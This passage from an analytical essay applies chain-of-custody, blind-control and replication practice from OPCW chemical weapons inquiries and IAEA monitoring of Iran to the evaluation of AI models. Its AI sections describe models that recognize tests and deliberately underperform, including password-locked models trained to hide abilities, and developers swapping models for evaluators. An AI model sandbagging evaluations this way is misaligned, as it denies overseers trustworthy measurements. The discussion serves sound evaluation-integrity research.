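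As a result, the mission's evidence varied widely in quality, as the OPCW (2017) reported. Members of the mission watched the autopsies of three victims on 5 April and took custody of the specimens. Three days later they watched hospital staff take blood from ten patients, seven of whom tested positive. The mission had a complete chain of custody for these samples.

Other people handled every sample from the town itself before the investigators received it. Nine days after the attack, non-governmental organizations supplied soil from the crater, two dead birds and hair from a dead goat. The Syrian government supplied its own samples in June, after its laboratory in Barzah had analysed them. An unnamed "volunteer" had collected these from the crater, according to Al-Bab (2017), a website on Middle Eastern affairs, and the government provided a video of the collection.

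The mission considered this material, which Sellström's team would probably have rejected in 2013. It asked for photographs, video and testimony about how each item was collected, and graded evidence as primary, secondary or tertiary, partly by how many steps separated the source from the mission. It conceded that it could not fully verify the chain of custody for samples it had not seen collected. Sellström's rule protects better against planted samples, but it also lets whoever controls the territory keep evidence out of a report by keeping inspectors out. Grading lets investigators use the evidence they can get, but critics can then correctly object that the chain of custody was not fully verified.

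Russia and its defenders made that complaint. Truthdig's *Syria's Alleged Sarin-Gas Attack*, an opinion article sympathetic to the objections, lists the lack of a site visit and the reliance on victims who had fled to Turkey. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian "No"?*, a Russian chemist and former UN inspector in Iraq attributed Russia's vetoes to concern about the quality of the investigation. The objection about Turkey has some merit, because custody of a blood sample starts when the blood is drawn. Even a perfect record therefore shows only that the patient was exposed to sarin, not where. Churkin had raised the same question about Ghouta.

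### How the investigators made up for the gap

The best remedy for doubts about custody was that the government and its opponents had both handed over samples. All of these contained sarin, which agreed with the blood tests. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, says that this helped to dispel the doubts and that all sides accepted that sarin had been used.

Agreement between enemies is weaker evidence when the same answer suits both of them. The government's account allowed for sarin in the town, since a witness it presented described a cloud over a "chemical warehouse" there. Its samples were therefore good evidence that the opposition had not invented the sarin, but they did not implicate the government.

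The Joint Investigative Mechanism, the UN and OPCW team responsible for naming the perpetrators, used samples that the OPCW had collected from Syria's declared stockpile in 2014. These contained DF, a substance used to make sarin. Laboratories found distinctive impurities in the DF and the same ones in the Khan Shaykhun sarin, including the sarin in the government's own samples. Edmond Mulet, who led the team, told the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017) that such a mixture would be very hard to copy even for someone who knew its composition. Only the government's enemies had a motive to plant that result in the government's samples, and they had not held them. The match is evidence of where the DF came from, but it does not show who released the sarin.

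The team also looked for evidence that nobody involved in the war had handled. Satellite images showed that the crater appeared on 4 April. The team explained in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017) that forensic institutes had checked where and when more than 250 photographs and videos were taken. The team also checked whether apparently separate accounts all came from one source.

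These measures were enough to establish that people had been exposed to sarin, which Syria did not dispute. But the Fact-Finding Mission had too little information to conclude firmly how the sarin was released. By the time the Joint Investigative Mechanism reported, somebody had disturbed the crater and filled it with concrete. Its experts thought an aerial bomb had most likely made the crater but could not completely rule out other causes. An early visit might have produced bomb fragments with a proper chain of custody, which would have mattered for attribution. The fragments might not have changed Russia's vote, since the much better record from Ghouta had not settled who was responsible there.

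Sellström, who became the Joint Investigative Mechanism's senior scientific adviser, later estimated that each of its one-year mandates yielded perhaps six months of effective investigation, because it had no permanent trained staff. He compared the job to a complex criminal inquiry that needs people with crime-scene skills, and admitted that he had no training as an inspector when he first became one. He recalled that some investigators thought the culprit so obvious that they refused to consider other scenarios. He warned that many people outside the West regard inspection bodies as Western instruments, partly because their experienced staff and intelligence often come from Western countries. A standing team of trained people from many countries would have helped with most of these problems, and could have reached witnesses and evidence sooner.

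### Uranium and continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors have a different custody problem, because the nuclear material they measure stays with the state they are checking. They depend on seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge between visits. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps when the inspectors return, they can rely on the earlier measurement without repeating all of it.

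The accounting behind it is simple. For any period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The nuclear material balance should be zero, within measurement error. Without continuity of knowledge or a new measurement, inspectors have no figure for the closing stock and cannot calculate the balance.

The IAEA also aims to be able to detect within one month that a state has diverted a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The agency sets this at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. According to Dawn's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from nuclear watchdog* (2026), the IAEA calculates that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the American strikes of June 2025, and inspectors last saw it on 10 June. At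 60%, that stock contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes how the chain of custody broke after Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June. The agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer to another site. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By September the agency had received no accounting reports since the attacks began and had visited only one safeguarded facility, the power plant at Bushehr. It had lacked access to the highly enriched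 uranium for more than two and a half months, so its monthly check was overdue.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

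In 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The resolution called for urgent verification to "re-establish continuity of knowledge", according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Iran replied that the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors. In November, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the agency of one-sided reporting and said cooperation would not improve while the present situation lasted (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026).

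The bombing interrupted the inspections, as Iran has argued, but Iran's suspension law and its refusal of access have since prolonged the gap. Some doubts also predated the bombing. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, the Board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, partly because of older questions about undeclared material.

The IAEA's inspectors had also made a custody mistake. After visiting the enrichment plant at Fordow in May 2025, they took some pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency returned the pages, expressed regret and said that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and objected to the two inspectors continuing in their role. The IAEA thought that response unjustified, but an agency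 that asks a state to account for all its nuclear material can expect that state to exploit the agency's own custody mistakes, even small ones.

If inspectors return, they will have to measure again, and the result may be ambiguous. Suppose they find 400 of the 440 kilograms. The missing 40 kilograms would contain 24 kilograms of uranium-235, almost a significant quantity. It might be under rubble, dispersed by an explosion or hidden in another building. Inspectors could have ruled out some of these possibilities if seals and cameras had stayed in place throughout. After a long gap in monitoring, they would have to rely on Iran's records, excavation and whatever traces remained.

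### What the sample is in an AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, the sample is the model together with everything that affects how it behaves during the test. The weights, which are the numerical parameters the developer set by training the model, are the most important part. But the same weights can produce very different results with different instructions, with or without a tool for running code, or with more time and text to work through the problem. A custody record that gives only the model's name is therefore too vague to identify what was tested.

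The evaluators can identify the weights with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. If somebody changes one number in the file, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The evaluators can therefore publish the fingerprint without revealing the weights, and anyone who holds the file can later check that it is the same one. A mismatch doesn't show that the model behaves very differently, because storing the weights at a slightly lower precision changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves in almost the same way.

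The same method works for logs. Each entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

If someone edits entry 5 in the log, every later fingerprint changes. The team signs the last fingerprint with a private digital key and immediately gives it to outsiders, so the team cannot later rewrite the log unnoticed.

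A log like this does not stop the team from leaving out a whole series of runs. A model that succeeds half the time would score at least 14 out of 20 in about 6% of test series. If the team ran five series and reported only the best, the chance of such a score would rise to about 26%. So the team needs to deposit its plan, including the number of runs, with somebody else before it starts.

Keeping a copy of an AI model, like reserving part of a soil sample, lets a second team repeat a disputed test. The model's output may not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a slightly different order, and the small differences that result can change the output. The second team would usually have to repeat the whole series of tests and compare success rates.

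### Open-weight and hosted models

Custody is much less of a problem for an open-weight model, because anyone who repeats the test can first compare the fingerprint of the weights with the developer's. If State A says that the evaluators altered the model, a sceptical government can compare the fingerprints and repeat the test itself. The developer's fingerprint also helps to show whether a dangerous copy circulating online is the released version or was changed later.

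Evaluators of a hosted model never hold the sample and can only send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can keep the same version label while replacing the weights, adding hidden instructions or switching on a filter. It can also recognize the evaluators' accounts and give them a different model from the one customers get. Evaluators can ask the same short questions before and after the test, and a large change in the answers would suggest a switch. This would not catch a developer that used a substitute throughout. A fingerprint does not solve the problem either, because the developer could supply the fingerprint of one file and run another.

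Secure hardware is the main proposal for closing this gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. The chip takes a fingerprint of the loaded code and weights, then signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. If the signed fingerprint is the same during the evaluation and in ordinary service, the evaluators tested the model that customers use. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. Scher and Thiergart point out this weakness in a related scheme for chips that report their own location.

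In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed that AI chips could also log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They list serious obstacles, including suppliers that one side does not trust. In a dispute between states, a government is unlikely to accept a signature from a chip that its rival's industry designed. As an alternative, they suggest building small clusters of computers that both sides can physically guard, where inspectors could rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. Much of this does not exist yet, so an outsider who doubts a hosted evaluation mostly has to trust the developer.

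### A custody record for State A's model

The table gives a possible record for the test in which State A's model completed a simulated intrusion in 14 of 20 runs. The dates are invented. The main entries apply if the model is open-weight, and the last column shows what changes if the developer hosts it.

| Date and time | What the team records | Who witnesses or signs | If the model is hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
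| 1 March, 09:00 | The plan: 20 runs, a time limit, a definition of success and a rule for crashes. The team deposits its fingerprint. | Team leader and observers from two uncommitted states | No change |
| 1 March, 11:00 | The team downloads the weights. Their fingerprint matches the developer's. | Two evaluators; an observer downloads a separate copy | The team records the version label and asks the developer to sign a fingerprint, which it cannot check |
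| 1 March, 15:00 | Fingerprints of the simulated network, instructions, tools and software, with all settings written out | Two evaluators and an observer | The developer may have added instructions that the team cannot see |
| 2 March, 08:00 | The team checks every fingerprint again, then disconnects the machines from the internet. | An observer seals the network ports | The machines stay online, and the team logs the time and reference number of every request |
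| 2–4 March | Full logs of runs 1 to 20. In run 9 a machine crashes, and the team counts a failure, as the plan requires. | The team signs each linked entry | The developer signs its own log of the same requests |
| 4 March, 18:00 | Result: 14 successes and 6 failures. The team sends the final fingerprint to the observers and to State A. | All observers | No change |
| 5 March | Three sealed drives hold the weights, the network and the logs. One stays with the team, one goes to a laboratory in an uncommitted state and one is for State A. | Each recipient checks the seal and signs a receipt | The drives hold no weights, so the team asks the developer to keep a sealed copy in joint custody |

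State A might still call the test rigged, but it would now have to say where in the process the rigging happened. If it alleges that runs are missing, it has to reconcile that with the plan the team deposited on 1 March. It would find it hard to maintain that the team tested a different model if the weights are open, but much easier if the model is hosted.

The outside witnesses are essential because a team that holds all the keys and all the copies could invent the whole record, and the fingerprints would still match. Observers make this harder, as the Syrian representatives did at Rotterdam airport. State A's own experts would be the most useful witnesses, and if State A declines an invitation to send them, the team should record that too.

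### Limits of a custody record

A record can be honest and complete even if the test measured the wrong thing. The simulated network in State A's example may have had no defenders, in which case 14 successes are weak evidence of success against a company that has them. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that treaty inspectors could verify that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, but somebody would still have to work out whether that limit addresses the danger.

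The record also starts too late to show that the evidence was genuine. At Ghouta, the inspectors could vouch for a rocket fragment from the moment they picked it up, but not for the week before. The equivalent period for an AI model is its training. If a solution to the simulated network had leaked onto the internet and into the training data, the model might have been repeating a known route, and every fingerprint would still match. A developer could also have trained the model to do badly whenever it recognizes a test. Evaluators can guard against a leak by building a new network after the model's release and keeping it secret until the runs are over. Hidden abilities are harder to guard against, because evaluators would need evidence from inside the model or from the people who trained it.

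## Independent replication and blind controls

A custody record can show that the right sample reached a laboratory, but not that the laboratory analysed it correctly. An accused government can still say that the chemists were careless or knew which answer their own government wanted. Investigators can respond by having a second laboratory repeat the analysis and by sending control samples along with the real ones.

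### How a laboratory qualifies to test for chemical weapons

Any laboratory in an OPCW member state can apply to become a designated laboratory. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, it must be accredited, usually under the ISO 17025 standard for testing laboratories, and must keep passing proficiency tests. In each test, it receives samples with unknown contents and has about two weeks to identify any chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It isn't given a shortlist, and the number of relevant chemicals is practically unlimited.

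The OPCW grades the results. To qualify, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests, and must normally take at least one test a year. If it does badly, the OPCW suspends it or withdraws its designation, and either way stops sending it real samples.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended. The laboratories with a C or D among their last three grades were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Both Russian laboratories, both Chinese ones and the Iranian one scored only As from 2023 to 2025, while Britain's Porton Down and the American Lawrence Livermore each had a B. These grades make it harder for Russia to argue that the system favours Western laboratories.

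Rival states also help run the tests. For a test on biomedical samples planned for early 2026, the OPCW (2025) chose Britain's Porton Down to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military medical laboratory to help evaluate the results.

### Controls and blanks

The OPCW also checks laboratories while they analyse real samples, because a laboratory that passed a test last year can still get a wrong result today. According to an OPCW description of its sampling procedure, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and set aside five in case the organization needs outside analysis. At least two laboratories carry out any such analysis.

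Laboratories receive the real sample along with a control sample, to which the organizers have added a known chemical, and a matrix blank, which a presentation hosted by AFAD, Turkey's disaster agency, describes as similar material with nothing added. If a laboratory misses the chemical in the control, its failure to find anything in the real sample is weak evidence that the sample is clean. A laboratory that reports a nerve agent in the blank may have contaminated equipment or chemists who are inventing results.

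These checks are strongest when they are blind, meaning the chemists can't tell which vial is which. Without blinding, a dishonest laboratory could behave well in every proficiency test and falsify only the samples that matter politically. That is much harder if it has to guess which samples matter.

A single correct answer is weak evidence, though, because a laboratory that raises a false alarm half the time still has an even chance of getting one blank right. After 60 correct blanks in a row, an outsider can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%. The years of graded tests are therefore better evidence of a laboratory's general reliability, while the control and the blank help to catch a mistake with this particular batch.

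### Salisbury and BZ

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed, according to former participants in the programme. On 12 March the British prime minister, Theresa May, told parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Russia denied it.

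Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the nerve agent. McLeish writes in *The Skripal case* that the OPCW's team collected environmental samples from the city and blood from all three victims between 21 and 23 March. Two designated laboratories analysed the blood and two others analysed the environmental samples. The British government said in its statement to the *OPCW Executive Council meeting* that all four detected the nerve agent. On 12 April the OPCW announced that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, though its public summary did not name the chemical or a culprit.

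Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had confidential information from a Swiss laboratory at Spiez. He read out what he said was part of its report, which described traces of BZ and its precursor in the samples. BZ is an incapacitating agent whose mental effects can last for days. Lavrov said that NATO countries had held it in their arsenals, that Russia and the Soviet Union had never developed it, and that the victims' symptoms fitted it better. Russia had asked the OPCW why its report left out the Swiss results, according to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* (2018).

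The OPCW answered on 18 April, when its director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council that the laboratories had found no other chemical in the Salisbury samples. The BZ precursor, known as 3Q, was in the control sample that the OPCW's laboratory had prepared, and two designated laboratories had detected and reported it (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2018).

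Their detection of 3Q was therefore evidence that they had done the work properly. It also suggests that the claim could have started as an honest mistake. Chemists who can't tell a control from a real sample will list what they find in both, and someone who sees only an extract could mistake the control chemical for a trace from Salisbury. But this wouldn't explain why Lavrov mentioned BZ itself as well as its precursor. The Swiss delegation said that Spiez would not have written a report in the language he quoted. *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* (Corder, 2018) reports that Britain's ambassador, Peter Wilson, said the Russians were either hacking laboratories or "making stuff up".

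### Why the OPCW could answer, and why few people were ready for the answer

The OPCW had chosen the control chemical before anyone made an accusation about it. Üzümcü also said that the OPCW's report reflected the 3Q result, which member states could check by requesting the full version. The report was dated 12 April, two days before Lavrov spoke. Russia had approved the OPCW's investigative procedures when members developed or updated them, according to *Novichok between opinion and fact*, an analysis on the arms-control blog The Trench.

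Russia's ambassadors to the UN and the OPCW did not mention BZ in their statements of 18 April, which Nebenzia sent to the Security Council (Nebenzia, 2018, *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative*), but they raised other objections. Nebenzia asked how one victim's blood could still contain intact nerve agent 18 days after exposure, and suggested that someone had injected it shortly before the sample was taken. Both said that Russia would not accept the conclusions without the laboratory data, and Nebenzia also demanded that Russian experts take part in the investigation. He pointed out that the OPCW had not found that Russia made the agent. That was true, because the laboratories' job was to identify the chemical. Tests by four more laboratories would not have helped establish who used it.

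TASS, the Russian state news agency, carried both Lavrov's claim and the OPCW's reply, so the explanation reached some of the people who had heard the accusation. But The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry was still expressing scepticism the next day.

The OPCW had publicly described its use of control samples 15 years earlier, in a paper explaining that staff repack samples with a control and a matrix blank (OPCW, 2003). But most people outside the field had never heard of the practice, so Lavrov's claim sounded plausible for four days and the true explanation came across as an excuse. Spiez couldn't clear this up, because its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying that it had taken part. The OPCW has a policy of not replying publicly to governments that criticize it. Even its web notice about the meeting, *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018),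 includes Üzümcü's opening remarks but not the explanation about 3Q.

The OPCW could have reduced this problem by explaining on 12 April that laboratories' reports routinely include chemicals from control samples. To prove that it hadn't invented the explanation afterwards, it could have published the cryptographic fingerprint of a note naming the control's chemical before sending the control out. It could then have released the note when somebody disputed the results. The note would need to include a long random number, because otherwise a laboratory could identify the chemical by computing the fingerprints of notes naming likely chemicals until one matched.

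Outsiders would still have had to trust the OPCW about the laboratories. To protect the laboratories' identities, it doesn't name them or share their full reports with member states. A reader who suspects NATO governments of interfering therefore can't tell whether all four were in NATO countries. By the capture formula, four laboratories under one government's influence should carry little more weight than one.

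### Yellow rain

Replication helped Britain in 2018 but had counted against the United States in the 1980s. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins against Hmong villagers in Laos and Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia. Official reports eventually listed about 400 alleged attacks. Refugees described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and they handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots.

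In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) reviewed the evidence after the US government had declassified much of it. Both had been leading critics of the allegation, but most of the laboratory results they cite came from the United States and friendly governments. They found that the United States had relied almost entirely on one contractor laboratory, at the University of Minnesota. This laboratory reported trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce naturally. Joseph Rosen, a chemist at Rutgers University, also reported them in a sample that ABC News had obtained.

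Other laboratories could not confirm the results. In *Chemical warfare evidence unconvincing*, Ashton, Meselson, Nowicke and colleagues (1985) pointed out that Rosen and Minnesota's Chester Mirocha had found toxins in all six of their environmental samples, while the US Army's laboratory had found none in at least 60. The number of samples the Army had tested later rose to 251.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Samples with trichothecenes |
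|---|---|---|
| Minnesota and Rutgers | 6 environmental | 6 |
| Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine | Nearly 40% |
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | 0 |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental and 20 biomedical | 0 |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | 0 |

A French defence laboratory found none either. If six contaminated samples had been scattered at random among the first 66, the chance of all six going to Mirocha and Rosen would have been about one in 91 million. Either the samples or the laboratories must have differed systematically.

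Splitting a single sample between laboratories can help explain why their results differ. A University of Minnesota laboratory reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2 in sample C-168-81, its highest reading from any alleged attack. The US Army laboratory and Porton Down tested their own portions of the sample and found none, though their tests should have detected a few parts per million. American intelligence analysts replied that the toxin had decomposed in the meantime. Meselson and Robinson answer that pure T-2 is stable and that no experiment appears to show it breaking down in those storage conditions.

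They suspect contamination at Minnesota, which had published more than twenty papers in the previous four years on work with substantial quantities of trichothecenes. Traces left on glassware could have produced false positives. Meselson (1985) noted after a visit that Porton Down ran blanks before and after each analysis and checked apparent positives by a different method. Minnesota's published work left out most details of its controls. A 1987 report from the US military's medical intelligence centre listed positive results for 24 of 146 people who had served as controls, about 16%.

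That is lower than the nearly 40% among samples from alleged victims, but the difference is unlikely to be a sign of real attacks, because most of the refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks. In an Army experiment on monkeys, the breakdown product of T-2 disappeared from the blood so fast that testing for it was useful only within six hours.

The yellow spots had a natural explanation. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down looked at one under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. Investigators eventually examined at least 100 samples, and all were mainly pollen. US officials suggested that the attackers had added the pollen to help the toxin stay in people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. She also found no two spots with the same mixture, even on the same leaf,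 whereas a weapon mixed in a Soviet factory should have been more uniform.

Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognized that the description matched bee faeces. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched bees near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over at least an acre in a few minutes. The bees flew too high to see easily. Chinese scientists had traced a "yellow rain" in Jiangsu province to bees in 1976, but Western investigators didn't learn of their article until 1983.

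Mirocha objected in The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* that the leaves on which he found toxins had no yellow spots, so the bee explanation was irrelevant. His objection was reasonable, because bees can explain what refugees saw and handed in, but not a positive laboratory test. The reason to doubt the toxin results is that attempts to replicate them failed.

A joint team from the US State and Defense departments also repeated the interviews. One Hmong man had earlier described seeing attacks on a village "with his own eyes", but told the team that he had heard about them from others. After two years the team cabled Washington that its information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The US government never publicly acknowledged this or withdrew its accusation. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons there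 apart from riot-control agents. In 1984, staff at Porton Down thought toxin attacks unlikely but did not rule out some other kind of chemical warfare.

The Army and Porton Down results are especially persuasive because they contradicted the laboratories' own government or its close ally. But they came after Haig had made the accusation, when admitting a mistake would have been embarrassing. At Salisbury, Britain also named Russia before the OPCW had tested anything, and was fortunate that its chemical analysis proved correct.

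### Repeating an AI evaluation

Replication is easier when there is something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a neutron detector that inspectors used to tell apart two identical-looking missiles, only one of which was banned by treaty. Trained experts could independently check its readings against an objective standard. The paper argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen.

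Evaluators can repeat a test of what a model does, and more runs reduce the error due to chance. If State A's model had scored 140 out of 200 instead of 14 out of 20, the 95% interval would narrow from about 48–85% to about 63–76%. But if the simulated network contains an accidental hint, the model will benefit from it in all 200 runs. Evaluators also couldn't learn much from 200 runs on one network about how the model would do on others.

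A second team can catch some of these mistakes. If it reruns the first team's software, it can find out whether that team left out failed runs, but it will repeat any error in the software. Building its own network avoids that error, though a lower score may only mean that the new network is harder. It makes sense to start with the original software and then try a new network.

Government institutes have begun to test AI models together. In July 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported on an exercise in which teams from Singapore, Britain, Japan, Kenya and several other members tested AI agents for hacking, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The teams mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and the models' scores were secondary. Joint testing provides a check that is missing when one government tests a rival's model alone, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. However,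 the network's ten founding members included neither China nor Russia, which both have laboratories on the OPCW's list. Agreement within the network would therefore do less to reassure someone who suspects Western governments of bias.

### Why 9 out of 20 does not refute 14 out of 20

Suppose State A's own experts repeat the test and get 9 successes in 20 runs. State A announces that this refutes the original finding, because the score is more than a third lower.

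The experts' result has a 95% interval of about 26% to 66%, which overlaps substantially with the original interval. Overlap is only a rough guide, so comparing the scores directly is better. If both teams were testing a model with the same success rate, their scores would differ by at least this much about 20% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). State A's team would have to score 6 or lower for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Each team would need about 60 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 70% from one of 45%.

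If the two teams used the same set-up, a neutral reader can combine their results. Together they saw 23 successes in 40 runs, which lowers the best estimate of the success rate from 70% to 58%, with an interval of about 42% to 71%. The combined results still support the original claim that the model could complete the intrusion, since State A's own experts saw it do so nine times.

### When a weak test looks like a failed replication

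A much lower score from State A would be harder to interpret, because drawing out a model's abilities takes skill. A team that gives the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, or that doesn't want to succeed, can get a low score from a very capable model and call it a failed replication.

Even the number of attempts allowed per run can change the result. If a model has a 20% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, a team that allows one attempt per run should expect 4 successes in 20 runs, while a team that allows five should expect about 13. Both teams could report honestly and still appear to contradict each other.

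Failed replications have to count as evidence, because a rule that ignored them would make a finding impossible to refute, and State A would be right to object. A well-documented success shows that the model got through, though, whereas a failure may only show that this team couldn't get it to. The negative results on yellow rain were credible because the laboratories could have detected the toxin at far lower levels than Minnesota had reported. AI evaluators need a similar way to show that their test would have worked on a capable model.

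Each team can test the disputed model alongside two controls, one model known to fail on the network and one known to succeed. Someone outside the team removes the models' names, and software runs the tests so that staff have little chance to recognize a model by its style. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Original team | State A's team, first scenario | State A's team, second scenario |
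|---|---|---|---|
| Known to fail | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Known to succeed | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Disputed model | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

In the first scenario, State A's team also did badly with the control model, which should have succeeded, so its low score for the disputed model suggests a weak test and is poor evidence about the model itself. In the second, State A's team did about as well with the control as the original team did. The gap between 14 and 3 then needs an explanation, because chance alone would produce one that large only about once in a thousand times. State A's instructions may have suited the control better than the disputed model, or the original team's network may have contained a hint that only the disputed model used. The teams could look for the cause by swapping set-ups and rerunning all three models.

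Controls can't rule out that a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly, and Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. Researchers have also built controls to study this problem, by training models to hide abilities. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which show certain abilities only when the instructions contain a password, and found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock those abilities. But in a 2025 exercise at the AI Security Institute, one group trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second group could not reliably tell which ones.

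If the disputed model is the first to complete the intrusion, no other model can serve as the successful control. The teams could instead start an older model partway through the intrusion, at a point from which it usually finishes. If State A's team can't get the older model to finish from there, the low score it reports for the new model should be given little weight.

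## Openness about method when some details must stay secret

Control samples did little to reassure the public about Salisbury because few people had heard of them. Any safeguard does little to reassure outsiders who can't see it. Investigators therefore gain by publishing how they work, but some of what they know could get a witness killed or help somebody make a weapon. They have to decide what to publish, when, and who may see the rest.

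### What to publish and what to withhold

| What investigators can disclose | Accusation it helps to answer | Usual reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the threshold, fixed in advance | They chose the threshold to fit the result | Seldom a good one |
| The procedure | Their method was poor or biased | A developer could train a model to pass the test |
| The raw data | They invented or selected the results | Witnesses' names, dangerous knowledge, trade secrets |
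| The reasoning | They started from the conclusion | It may reveal a confidential source |
| Errors and departures from the plan | They are hiding something | Embarrassment, or a flaw that attackers could still use |

State A's evaluators could have announced beforehand that 10 successes in 20 runs would count as a dangerous ability, which would have revealed almost nothing. Nobody could then say that they picked the threshold to suit the 14 successes they observed.

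Some reasons for secrecy last longer than others. A doctor who describes a chemical attack may need anonymity for decades if relatives live under the accused government. Laboratory notes on a nerve agent also stay dangerous. A company's training methods lose their commercial value as rivals catch up. Test questions need to stay out of models' training data only while evaluators are using them. This is the easiest kind of secrecy to reconcile with openness, because evaluators can choose a date to retire a set of questions and publish it.

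### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The OPCW classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them even after they leave, and they may share confidential material only with colleagues who need to know it. They must check that any outside recipient is authorized before sending it. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which it issued after somebody leaked an internal document about the Douma attack, sets out these rules. Staff also need permission to speak to journalists, give talks or write about their work, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria*.

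In the Douma investigation, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission consulted three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. The OPCW gave their fields but withheld their names to protect them from outside interference. It also kept witnesses anonymous for their safety.

Al-Bab has spent years rebutting people who deny the Syrian attacks, so its criticism of these rules carries some weight. It argues that the OPCW's designers thought transparency unnecessary because the organization would employ qualified scientists and consult the best experts, who could be trusted without explaining how they reached their conclusions. In Syria, this left the OPCW open to activists' claims that investigators had selected evidence to reach a "pre-ordained" conclusion.

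Anonymity also removes much of what Goldman's layperson relies on, because outsiders can't check an unnamed expert's credentials, interests or track record. They can't find out, for example, whether a ballistics specialist works for a NATO defence ministry. They can judge only the expert's argument, so a body that hides its experts' names has more reason to publish their working. Publishing an engineering model of a falling gas cylinder endangers no witness, and other engineers could rerun it if they had the inputs and the code. The body could also say what kind of employer each expert has and whether any declared a conflict of interest.

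After the leak, the OPCW announced more confidentiality training, with a yearly declaration from all staff, and a comparison of its rules with those of six other international organizations. These steps may prevent another leak, but they don't help readers who felt they were being asked to take the conclusions on trust.

### Full reports for governments and cleared reviewers

In the Salisbury case, the OPCW published a summary and let member states request the full report. This works well for governments with their own chemists. It does less for the public, because anyone who holds a confidential document can quote from it selectively to people who can't check. A good public summary would therefore list, by type, everything the full report contains.

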